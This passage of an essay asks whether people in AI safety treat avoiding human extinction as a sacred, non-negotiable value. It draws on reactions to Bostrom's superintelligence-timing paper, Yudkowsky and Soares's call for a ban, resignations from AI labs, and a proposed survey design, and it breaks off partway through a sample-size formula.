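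Only five to seven people answered, so the median could easily have been different. Respondents also had different ideas of doom. One would accept a risk of up to 80%, but explained that this was mostly a risk of AI taking control fairly gently, after which it might cure ageing and end poverty. The question also invited people to consider other dangers that AI might prevent, so those who accepted some risk may have been trading it for a lower risk of something else.

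One appalled reader argued that choosing an acceptable probability meant choosing how many people one was willing to kill, and that a million and a billion were both "monstrous" answers. He wrote that nobody may do something worse than the Holocaust in expectation, however much they wanted immortality, space travel or an end to factory farming.

This comment shows all three markers. A billion is a thousand times a million, and Zhang had readily scaled his price by the same factor when he was buying. But two of the reader's phrases leave room for other explanations. He said the exact estimate was irrelevant for "non-extreme values", so he may have been willing to tolerate a tiny risk. He also objected to anyone deciding "unilaterally" to gamble with everyone's lives, which is a complaint about consent.

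Someone else on the same forum replied calmly and asked about the terms of the trade he found unspeakable. They pointed out that even a 0.01% risk of extinction comes to about a million expected deaths, then asked about the billions of people who might die without AGI over the coming decades and the engineered pandemics it might prevent. They also asked whether a vote at the United Nations would make the risk acceptable, if his objection was to acting unilaterally. That was the right question, because someone who objects only to the lack of consent could say yes.

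### Campaigners who want a ban

Some of the best-known people in AI safety appear to refuse every such deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call for a global ban on advanced AI development "for a long period of time" in the online *Resources for Chapter 13* of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky had already demanded a shutdown in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), arguing that otherwise everyone will die, including children who never chose the risk.

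Their stated reasons don't include repugnance at the technology itself. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, also written for the book's website, they call themselves "ardent fans of most technology" and reject the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back from anything that might be dangerous. They say the danger here is not remote, and that superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human, would very probably kill everyone if companies built it on the present course. They also want humanity to build it someday, once people understand it much better.

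The AI ban that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose is meant to end, at least in principle. On the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that nobody can monitor AI development for ever and that the world will need some other solution. But Bostrom notes that their proposed treaty has no time limit.

*But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* discusses the argument that superintelligence could cure diseases much sooner, so each year of delay means more deaths. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this would be true if superintelligence didn't kill the patients along with everyone else. They think sick people would have better odds with gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrower AI tools for medical research, or with having their brains preserved until medicine can revive them. They add that nobody has asked the sick whether they want to endanger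 their families for the chance of a cure.

Yudkowsky and Soares weigh the benefits against the risk, and their forecast makes the choice easy, because almost certainly nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits. Their argument therefore depends on the forecast, which an absolute rule would not. They treat disbelief in the danger as a separate matter, and use the word "madness" only for those who accept that everyone would probably die and want to go ahead anyway. A reviewer in Lawfare, which publishes analysis of law and security, disputes the forecast. The reviewer says the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to make AI pursue the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. A reader persuaded by the review could abandon the case for a ban without changing any of their values.

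But Yudkowsky and Soares also come close to denying that there is anything to trade. They call "now or never" a "false dichotomy", because humanity could take the time to build superintelligence safely and still have its benefits later. They argue that backing off is best for people alive today, the sick, the long-term future and even any future artificial minds. Baron and Leshner found that people were more likely to say such conflicts could be avoided when both options involved a protected value. In politics, one option is seldom best on every count. That might be true here if the other option really would destroy everything, so how suspicious we should be of the claim depends on how much we doubt that forecast.

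Yudkowsky and Soares direct their anger at one kind of trade. They write that some people would privately risk everyone on Earth for a small chance of living for ever themselves, and call this "mustache-twirling villainy". This is moral outrage at an explicit trade-off, but most people would probably feel it, since the gambler would be risking other people's children for his own immortality. It would be stronger evidence of a sacred value if Yudkowsky and Soares reacted the same way to someone who offered everybody a large benefit in return for a tiny risk.

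In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky says he would accept a large risk from an AI that could carry out a "pivotal" task, meaning one drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. If such an AI had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, he writes, "I'll take it." Smaller chances of killing fewer people would be "a nice luxury". A 49% chance of a billion deaths is 490 million expected deaths.

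No one with an absolute rule against gambling with lives could write that. But it doesn't show that he would gamble with lives for money, because he was accepting a possible catastrophe to avoid what he thought was near-certain extinction. A person who put survival above all else would make the same choice.

According to *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Yudkowsky dislikes it when people swap their probabilities of doom, and would rather they named the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. An engineer who has to meet a fire code thinks in a similar way, taking safety as a requirement and looking for the easiest way to meet it. Someone who put survival first might prefer to discuss policy this way, but so might someone who had already compared the harms and found extinction far worse than any policy likely to prevent it.

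A commenter in the same discussion complained that people in AI safety talk too much about eliminating risks and too little about reducing them. He suggested asking which AI policy would most reduce total existential risk, from AI and everything else. He thought the answer might be to do nothing, or even to speed AI up, for people who think AI is less dangerous than Yudkowsky does or who worry more about other threats.

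## How readers received a paper that weighed extinction against longer life

In February 2026, Bostrom made a detailed case for moving quickly in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He calculated how large a risk of extinction people should accept for a chance of living for centuries. The economics blog Marginal Revolution posted about the paper under the same title that year, and Bostrom shared the full text on LessWrong, a forum whose members have argued about AI risk for well over a decade.

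Bostrom's paper presented many people committed to AI safety with an explicit trade-off, with numbers, between extinction risk and longer life, and they wrote down what they thought of it. Nobody designed this as an experiment, but if these readers hold survival sacred, they should have been angry at Bostrom for making the comparison at all, not just for getting it wrong.

### The trade on offer

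Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the popular comparison, because people who refuse the operation will die too. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that everyone would permanently face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

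(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%.

Later models allow for a delay while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls each year by a tenth of its current level. On Bostrom's assumptions, the best delay is about eight months, when the risk is still nearly 19%. Another year of research would reduce the risk by about two percentage points. But one person in 40 would die during that year, and about four in five of them would have survived the earlier launch, so the extra wait would lose about as many lives as it saved. Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should hurry until they can build AGI and then pause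 briefly before deploying it.

All of these models count only people who are alive now. This surprised many readers, because Bostrom had based his arguments in earlier papers on future generations. He left future generations for later work, and wrote that his results did not by themselves support any policy.

### What LessWrong readers objected to

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* received roughly 25 top-level comments on LessWrong. Two were clearly delighted, and most of the others were critical, often on several grounds.

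| Kind of objection | Example |
|---|---|
| Gap in the model | Ordinary medical research might extend lives without superintelligence |
| Rejected premise | People care whether humanity continues, as well as how long they live |
| Consent | The surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own wishes |
| Attack on character | Only "a monstrous person" would take this risk at high odds of failure |
| Anger at the question | Calculating the best launch date is like choosing the best time "to enact horror" |

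Most of the criticism concerned gaps in the model or premises that readers rejected. One reader asked what would happen if only 3,000 billionaires could get the treatments. If each gained 1,360 years, the world's average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours. Another pointed out that AI could leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controlled it, which might be worse than death. Several recommended cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later, as a safer way to seek a very long life.

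One reader rewrote the timing model in code and asked what would happen if people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% starting risk and the same rate of progress, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell by 112 years, from 1,120 to 1,008, while the extinction risk at launch fell by about 12 percentage points, from nearly 19% to about 6%. The reader also found a mistake in one of Bostrom's tables, which gave a delay of 14.3 years instead of 31.4.

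Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected to the paper's premises. He wrote that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of healthy years of life leaves most of this out. He also expected people to quote the paper's slogans as an argument for acceleration and forget its caveats. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. He said he would not endorse the paper's moral view as the whole truth, but thought it deserved some weight in what he called a "moral parliament", which takes several moral views into account.

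Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, compared the paper's moral view to that of someone who doesn't mind killing other people to avoid dying, and called that goal "deeply sociopathic". He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything on slim hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

Bostrom replied that governments care little about people who might exist thousands of years from now. Habryka pointed to nuclear waste rules that cover the coming centuries, and Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on the comfort of current citizens and leave their debts to future citizens.

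Habryka's explanation of his anger doesn't fit outrage at a taboo trade-off very well, although the anger looks like that. He agreed that it was worth working out what follows from a moral view, provided that the author keeps saying "if". He objected that Bostrom had called surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it was appropriate only for people who gave future generations no weight. He said he would object in the same way to a paper that opposed AI because of job losses without addressing whether job losses were bad. If so, his anger didn't depend on which side the argument favoured, whereas anger in defence of a sacred value should. But he was only predicting his own reaction, and he could be wrong.

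Another participant put the chance of AI ruin well above 50% and disagreed with Bostrom's conclusions, but still defended him. They told Habryka that calling the view selfish "reflects poorly on you", because some people who devote their lives to helping others sincerely hold it. People defending a sacred value should want to punish even those who tolerate an offence against it. This participant instead criticized Habryka, whose fears they shared, for being too harsh on Bostrom, and the two went on to discuss moral philosophy.

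The angriest commenter accused Bostrom of dishonesty and asked for an apology. But they condemned taking the risk "at high odds of failure", which leaves open whether they would accept a small risk. They also called the paper's content "fine" and objected to its framing. They argued that a patient who chooses surgery risks his own life, while a failed launch would also kill everyone else.

Readers showed some sign of a wish to punish. One compared Bostrom's plan to speeding towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. Another replied that if anyone did that with their family in the car, they would make sure the driver regretted it, though most parents would probably say the same about a real driver.

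### The predicted taboo

One admirer of the paper expected readers to receive it badly "because it violates a major taboo in the community". In the admirer's view, people in AI safety avoid admitting that pausing AI development could gravely harm billions of living people by delaying medical progress. A community that held extinction risk sacred might well have such a taboo.

Most replies to this comment argued about whether it was true. One critic said that many LessWrong readers were terrified of losing their own parents and children to AI, so it was unfair to suggest that they cared only about the distant future. Another denied that a pause would do harm, arguing that a cancer patient can sue the factory that gave him the disease but not the scientist who retired a year before finding a cure. The admirer answered that a government-imposed pause was more like holding a gun to a surgeon's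 head. Someone else suggested that people alive today might be better off with slower progress, because fast progress could bring mass unemployment and concentrate power.

Nobody in this exchange told the admirer to drop the subject. When the admirer accused one critic of ignoring most of the paper, the critic apologised for giving that impression and explained their objection again.

The distinction between doing harm and withholding a benefit resembles omission bias, which tends to accompany protected values. But courts make the same distinction, and a person can apply it to cancer research without treating anything as sacred.

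The admirer also used some of the strongest moral language in the exchange. They called it "a ghastly moral stance" to let potential future people outweigh everyone alive today, and said they would reject it even if they thought acceleration was riskier. But they freely admitted that their case for acceleration depended largely on the risk being low, so they were still weighing the practical options while rejecting a moral theory outright.

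The thread can't show how often people had kept quiet about medical benefits before Bostrom raised them. But Yudkowsky and Soares, at least, had already answered an argument much like his on their book's website.

### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. The reader who had rewritten the model in code noticed an awkward consequence. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years per person, compared with 40 without a launch. So on the simplest model, people should accept this launch just as readily as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone.

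The reader expected people to find the deal "morally reprehensible", and argued that Bostrom's gamble was worse still for anyone who cared even slightly about future generations. If 3% of humanity survived, about 240 million people could have children and rebuild, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do so.

Bostrom replied that his model showed only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" on that basis. His later models included other considerations. He also thought there might be a moral difference between deliberately killing a random part of the population and allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers were identical. And some people care about unequal outcomes, which would certainly result from a lottery that 3% of people win.

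The objection is strong against the simplest model, but it is weak evidence that the reader held extinction risk sacred. Much of its force comes from the idea that nobody may kill some people to benefit others. Most people would also condemn a surgeon who killed one healthy patient to give organs to five sick ones, even though humanity's survival isn't at stake.

The reader called the deal "horrible", thanked Bostrom for his answer, and admitted having overlooked inequality. Turning to his later models, they calculated that if the risk started at 50% and safety research cut it by 5% of its current level each year, the launch would go ahead with the risk still at 32%. A researcher who recorded only the word "horrible" would have counted this as outrage and missed that the reader was also willing to compare outcomes.

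### Häggström's reply

The statistician Olle Häggström was angrier than most of the commenters. In *Full speed ahead!*, he counts Bostrom among the people who have most influenced his thinking about AI, but calls acceleration "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. He describes Bostrom's restriction to living people as a "deniability clause", because if critics attack the advice as reckless, Bostrom can say that he was only following one moral view to its conclusion. Häggström says this infuriates him, and that Bostrom should take responsibility for what he chooses to study first and what he postpones.

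Häggström's essay expresses moral outrage by any ordinary standard, and it concerns an explicit trade-off involving human extinction. But he also writes that Bostrom insists "as one should" on considering both the pros and the cons of an action. He would be unlikely to praise Bostrom for making the comparison if he thought the comparison itself was wrong.

Häggström objects that Bostrom's analysis counts only the welfare of people now alive. He cares about future generations, so the analysis doesn't represent his interests, even though he is one of the people it counts. He also expects that an average person would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and would find the offer absurd.

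That would be a refusal to trade, but Häggström cites no survey to support this. People might also refuse because they didn't believe in the thousand-year life, as many opponents of genetically modified food apparently didn't believe in its benefits.

Häggström's argument from consent is more revealing. He asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, because requiring everyone to agree would amount to a total ban, which he says even he might find "a bit much". Someone who put survival above everything else could not accept this, because a majority might vote for the gamble. Häggström seems to be defending people's right to decide what risks they face, and he finds Bostrom's silence on the matter "shockingly elitist".

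He had also objected to an earlier calculation of Bostrom's that supported the opposite side. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives. In a 2016 book, Häggström said he felt extremely uneasy at the thought of politicians taking this literally. Anyone mainly concerned that people undervalue survival should have welcomed that calculation. His discomfort with both suggests that he distrusts extreme calculations as a guide to policy, whichever side they support.

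He worries that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, will read the paper and feel encouraged to press ahead without asking for anyone's consent. This worry also helps to explain his anger.

### A tragic trade-off or a taboo one

Bostrom weighed lives against lives, which is closer to a tragic trade-off than a taboo one. Going by Tetlock's hospital experiment, readers should have respected him for deliberating at length. His paper has 14 tables in the main text and seven technical appendices, and one critic said they respected its "depth and detail". But Habryka thought the answer was obvious once Bostrom had chosen his moral view, and that the rest was "just fancy dress-up work".

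Some hostile readers described the trade differently than the paper did. One wrote of "possibly murdering everyone in a mad bid for immortality", which sets human survival against a selfish wish and sounds much more like a taboo trade-off. Neither description is obviously wrong, because a treatment that lets a dying woman live to 1,400 both saves her life and gives her something no human has ever had. These readers may have been angry because they saw the trade as taboo, or they may have described it that way because they were already angry.

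Someone who places a very high but finite value on survival could be just as angry. In the example with an eight-month delay, the remaining risk of nearly 19% amounts to about 1.5 billion expected deaths among people now alive. If a respected engineer recommended weak concrete for a dam, the people living below it would be furious even if they placed only a finite value on lives. Readers who thought an AI company might take Bostrom's advice had a similar reason for anger.

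Anger that grew as the benefit improved would be a better sign of a sacred value. Ginges and colleagues found this pattern among absolutist settlers. Nobody systematically varied the benefit for this paper's readers, but one reader who thought people might live far longer than 1,400 years still judged the argument roughly correct for someone with selfish preferences. They objected that the argument would change dramatically for anyone who cared about their descendants, but showed no sign of being offended by the larger benefit.

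A separate post on the same forum, *Nick Bostrom*, summarised the paper and drew no outrage. It criticised Bostrom for neglecting how much people care about the human species continuing and for ignoring outcomes worse than extinction, both of which also came up in the longer discussion. The post got three replies, all about someone having already posted the paper and the site's poor search function. So the paper's argument didn't provoke everyone who came across it, although three replies are too few to tell how most readers felt.

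Comments may also understate the anger. LessWrong users value calm argument, and Habryka said he felt confused at the start of the comment in which he wrote "deeply sociopathic". A reader who found the whole comparison repulsive could have written about medical research instead, or closed the page. But people who liked the paper or didn't care about it also had less reason to comment.

### The dispute over Mechanize

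Matthew Barnett, a member of the effective altruism community, had already written in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that slowing AI had become a "sacred" value that united much of the community more than its other values did. He also complained of a strong backlash against people who favour faster AI development. Barnett helped to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, in April 2025.

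Barnett was well placed to notice hostility, but he was also one of its targets. Because he had founded a company, Mechanize, critics might have accused him of putting profit ahead of safety, or felt that a former ally had changed sides. People get angry about both even when no sacred value is involved. One member of the forum told him that reasonable people would disagree about AI, and that he could still call himself an effective altruist if he was sincere about his reasons for founding Mechanize. People who held a sacred value would be unlikely to accept sincerity as an excuse for violating it.

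Barnett's accusation is also about slowing AI, which is a means of preventing extinction. Someone could treat a slower pace as non-negotiable and still accept some risk of extinction for other reasons.

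## Resignations, protests and work inside AI companies

People who leave a well-paid job over extinction risk, or refuse money offered for their silence about it, provide better evidence of how they value survival than people who write angry comments, because they give up money. Several have done so since 2024. Many others who fear extinction work for the companies that they think might cause it.

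### What devoted actors do

The anthropologist Scott Atran, the psychologist Ángel Gómez and their colleagues study people they call devoted actors, who hold a sacred value and also feel one with a group that shares it, a feeling they call identity fusion. They measure fusion by asking people how far a small circle marked "me" overlaps with a larger one that stands for the group. Sheikh, Gómez and Atran (2016), in *Empirical Evidence for the Devoted Actor Model*, proposed that the combination of a sacred value and fusion makes people willing to make sacrifices and take extreme actions to defend the value. Devoted actors should also reject payment, as the absolutists did in Ginges and colleagues' study of peace deals.

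The sacrifice can be nonviolent. *What Sustains Wars*, a recent account of the same research, includes giving up material or social benefits, so giving up a job would count.

Gómez and Atran (2017), in *The devoted actor's will to fight*, interviewed 56 Kurdish and Arab fighters who had fought Islamic State at the village of Kudilah in northern Iraq. Each fighter had to choose between groups he felt one with and values he held sacred, such as an independent Kurdistan. 86% put at least one value ahead of a group, and 59% put one ahead of their family. The fighters also said which of five things they would do for a value: die, let their family suffer, kill civilians, carry out a suicide attack, or torture women and children. Those who had put a value ahead of their family were willing to do more of these things. In a similar online study of 545 people in Spain, more than 77% chose their family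 over the value.

These are mostly statements about what people would do. To check them against behavior, Gómez and Atran noted that 29 of the 56 fighters had battle wounds, and that the wounded were willing to sacrifice more. But being wounded may have deepened the fighters' commitment as well as resulted from it. All the fighters also held something sacred and felt one with some group, so the study can't show how much a soldier without a sacred value would sacrifice. Another of the online studies, with 816 people, did compare people with and without a sacred value. Those who felt one with Spain and held democracy sacred were the most willing to make sacrifices after a reminder of the 2004 Madrid train bombings, but this combination explained only about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

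People may make large sacrifices without being devoted actors. Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues (2021), in *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice*, compared three possible motives in six studies, some of them about gun rights. People might sacrifice for a cause because someone has asked them to compromise it for personal gain, because it matches their sense of right and wrong, or because it has become part of who they are. Only the first motive involves a sacred value, but any of the three could lead someone to resign.

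### People who gave something up

Daniel Kokotajlo is the clearest case of someone refusing money. He joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress, and came to believe there was a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. In April 2024 he resigned, telling his team that he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

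Kokotajlo refused. A New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald said he was prepared to forfeit all his shares, which were worth roughly $1.7 million and made up the vast majority of his net worth. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts their value at about $2 million, and *OpenAI Exodus* says they made up 85% of his family's net worth. After journalists revealed the agreements that May, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. Kokotajlo may therefore have lost nothing, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused.

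A devoted actor would have refused too, but so might someone who had weighed the money against the risk. Linch Zhang was comfortable paying $100 million to reduce extinction risk by one basis point. At that price, $1.7 million buys a reduction of about one in 600,000. If Kokotajlo thought that speaking freely would reduce the risk by more than that, he should have refused to sign even if he had planned to give all the money to AI safety. He may also have been defending something other than survival, since TIME describes him as choosing his "freedom to speak up". Many people with no opinion about extinction would be furious with an employer who threatened to take back their pay unless they kept quiet.

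Kokotajlo had spent two years at OpenAI. In an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he said that he regretted not leaving sooner but didn't regret joining, because he had learned useful things and had probably made a positive difference. He mentioned friends who still worked on safety there and didn't criticise them for it. Someone who thought it wrong to take any part in a dangerous project would find it hard to look back on those years so calmly.

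Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns general abilities from large amounts of data. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and said he was leaving the industry. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares were due to vest (*Scoop*, 2026).

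Coxon said one advantage of leaving without the shares was that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Companies can benefit from talk of how powerful their products are, so a warning is more believable from someone who won't profit from it. A person who put a finite value on survival could easily think that credibility worth the money. Coxon also kept his shares in OpenAI, the other company he accused. Baron and Leshner's participants who held forests as a protected value objected to buying shares of that kind. Coxon already owned his and may plan to give the proceeds away, but he doesn't seem to treat all money from AI companies as tainted.

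His complaint was also partly a prediction. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

David Robinson's objections to OpenAI were more practical. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026 that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him arguing that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

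Robinson wants AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear power plants. That standard is demanding, but it allows some risk, because regulators license nuclear plants knowing that they could have an accident. Someone who refused any risk would have to ask for a stricter one.

Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned, would also accept measures that leave some risk. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he writes that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI systems smarter than any human. Yet he thinks that holding AI progress to its present pace, which he calls extremely fast, could be "a win". He was moving to METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, and he wanted companies to disclose more and submit to outside checks.

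The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* describes the resignation letter of Mrinank Sharma, who led safety research at Anthropic. He wrote of constant pressure to "set aside what matters most", which sounds like a reference to a sacred value, but the letter was about several world crises, not only extinction.

Some campaigners have risked their health instead of their income. In September 2025 protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of AI companies, including Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. Going without food for days is hard to fake, and it fits the devoted-actor prediction at least as well as a resignation does. But people have also gone on hunger strike for things they were willing to bargain over, such as better prison conditions. A protester might choose a hunger strike because it attracts reporters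 and puts pressure on a company.

### People who stay

The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to him. Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Hubinger, who stayed in his job, also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

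He could do this and still hold survival sacred. Benton, whom Hubinger managed, says many of his former colleagues feel they face a dilemma, because less conscientious people will take their place if their companies stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if their companies continue. Since both options put survival at risk, this is a tragic trade-off rather than a taboo one.

Suppose a safety researcher believes that she lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million compared with her likely replacement. That saves 8,000 lives in expectation, so she should stay. But if she also believes that her reputation helps the company recruit and raise money, speeding up the race enough to raise the risk by two in a million, she should leave. Two people who care only about survival could make opposite choices because they disagree about what a company would do without them.

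Leaving an AI company can look less committed than staying. Lawfare points out that safety staff who left OpenAI gave up perhaps their best chance to work on the problem they considered most important, and argues that they would do so only if the company had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety work. But employees may also leave because they want to speak freely, or because they refuse on principle to take part in something dangerous, however much difference they could make from inside. Only the refusal on principle resembles a protected value as Baron and Leshner describe it.

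Pay makes it harder to interpret the conduct of people who stay. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis summarised in Newser's *OpenAI Showers Workers With Record $1.5M Stock Packages* (2025). That is nearly as much in one year as Kokotajlo had been prepared to lose in total, although a few very large awards may have raised the average. A devoted actor who thought it right to stay might give most of the money away or feel uncomfortable about it, but accepting a salary for safety work is not the same as accepting money to add risk. Benton says Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was money in language models.

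Money could also affect people's beliefs without any conscious trade. Kokotajlo warned that a company's incentives, along with majority opinion, shape what its employees consider reasonable, so it is unsurprising when they conclude that humanity would be better off if their company won the race. Someone in this position might sincerely refuse to trade any amount of safety for money and still come to believe, partly because of her large salary, that her work makes everyone safer. An interviewer who asked only about her values would not detect the salary's influence.

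Anthropic's own decisions raise the same difficulty. The company had promised to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks, but has since removed that pledge, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives': AI researcher quits Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026, it gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally. The main argument for such a change is that if one company pauses and its rivals don't, less careful developers will have the most advanced AI. According to Stanciuc, nobody in the industry thinks they can stop alone, because the lead would pass to "whoever is least worried about it".

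Anthropic replaced a promise to halt regardless of what others did, which resembles an absolute rule about one's own acts, with a policy that depends on what rivals do. People who weigh outcomes behave this way, but so would a company that wanted to keep selling its products. An offer from every rival to pause together would help distinguish the two explanations, since a company that had dropped its pledge only because of competition should accept the offer. However, Benton notes that companies that agreed to restrain themselves together could face antitrust liability.

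### Condemnation of people who stay

If the AI safety community had a sacred value, its members should want to punish or shun colleagues who compromise on it. The most prominent appeal to those colleagues, Yoshua Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), is fairly gentle. Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, wrote on 8 October that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Read literally, this rejects any trade-off, and it is about as plain a statement of an absolute value as anyone in the field has made.

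But he also wrote that he was not judging people who stay, and that they have real reasons to do so, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He blamed his own past work on motivated reasoning, saying he had believed whatever allowed him to continue. Bengio was more critical of the companies' chief executives. He said they had often spoken about the risk without doing enough about it, and he rejected their argument that they must win the race because their rivals can't be trusted.

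Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that is trying to build AI that won't scheme against people. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. Building any advanced AI presumably carries some risk of catastrophe, however small, so Bengio must either think LawZero's work reduces the overall risk or mean less than he literally said, as many of Baron and Leshner's participants did.

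Some of the harshest condemnation came from outside AI safety. The writer Cal Newport responded to Hubinger's estimate with an essay titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. People with no special commitment to preventing extinction can still be shocked when someone gives a one-in-ten chance that his industry will kill everybody and keeps working in it.

### The people nobody counts

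All these cases became public because someone did something striking, but most people who leave a job over their principles probably tell only a few friends. Even public resignations get very uneven attention. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asks why Coxon's warning spread so widely when others had said much the same thing before him. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day.

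People who compromise are even harder to see. Since at least 2017, OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, most of them probably did. Those who signed had little reason to say so publicly. If 50 people who feared extinction had signed and one had refused, newspaper readers would know only about the one who refused.

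Kokotajlo estimated that by August 2024 only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of advanced AI at OpenAI were still there. He described those who left as "individually giving up", but he couldn't speak for all of their reasons, and some may have wanted a better job. Of those who stayed, some may have been waiting for their shares to vest and others may have thought they were preventing a disaster.

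Lists of resignations also leave out safety researchers who turned down an offer from a frontier company and stayed at a university, some of whom may have given up more money than Coxon did. Nobody can tell from press reports whether such quiet refusals are more or less common than quiet compromises.

A useful count would cover everyone who faced a similar choice and include the sums they accepted as well as those they refused. OpenAI's exit agreements came close to providing one. The company made much the same demand of everyone who left, and it presumably has records of who signed and how many shares they owned. If people were weighing money against their freedom to warn the public, those with $5 million at stake should have signed more often than those with $50,000. Among people who held that freedom sacred, the amount should have made little difference.

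An analyst would also need to know which former employees feared extinction, and to compare them with colleagues who didn't. Former employees with more shares had often worked at the company longer, and may already have been more loyal to it. The agreements also offered money for silence, which is at most indirectly an offer of money for a greater risk of extinction. Job offers would be closer to such an offer, particularly if a company had offered the same safety researchers one post that made its models safer and a better-paid one that made them more powerful.

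## How the markers could be tested directly

Companies are unlikely to release records of their job offers, but a small team could study the same question with an online survey. The team would offer people committed to AI safety hypothetical trades involving extinction risk, vary the terms, and compare their answers with those of people who care more about other things.

### Whom to ask

The committed respondents should include AI safety researchers, funders and campaigners. The team would also need three comparison groups. Global-health donors are used to weighing lives against money, but for a different cause. AI developers who don't work on safety know the technology and have a stake in it. Members of the public would show how most people answer such questions.

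Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) used a similar design in *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, comparing 119 effective altruists and 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger with 176 demographically similar members of the public. The effective altruists were more willing than either other group to endorse harming a few people to benefit many. Many safety researchers are effective altruists, so they might accept a trade that horrifies the public just because they accept most trades. Comparing them with global-health donors from the same movement would help to rule this out. Such donors should be easy to find. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers the survey by Berg and colleagues and a parallel one of about 250 effective altruists, who rated global health as a more promising cause than AI risk.

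The team should also match the groups by sex. Men outnumbered women almost nine to one among AE Studio's alignment researchers. In one of Baron and Leshner's experiments, men with protected values would allow a harm in 34% of cases, compared with 13% for women with protected values. A public sample that was half women might therefore look more absolutist simply because it included more women.

Suppose that 40% of safety researchers would refuse every trade, but only 20% of developers would. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

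n = [1.96 √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7) + 0.84 √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8)]² / (0.4 − 0.2)²

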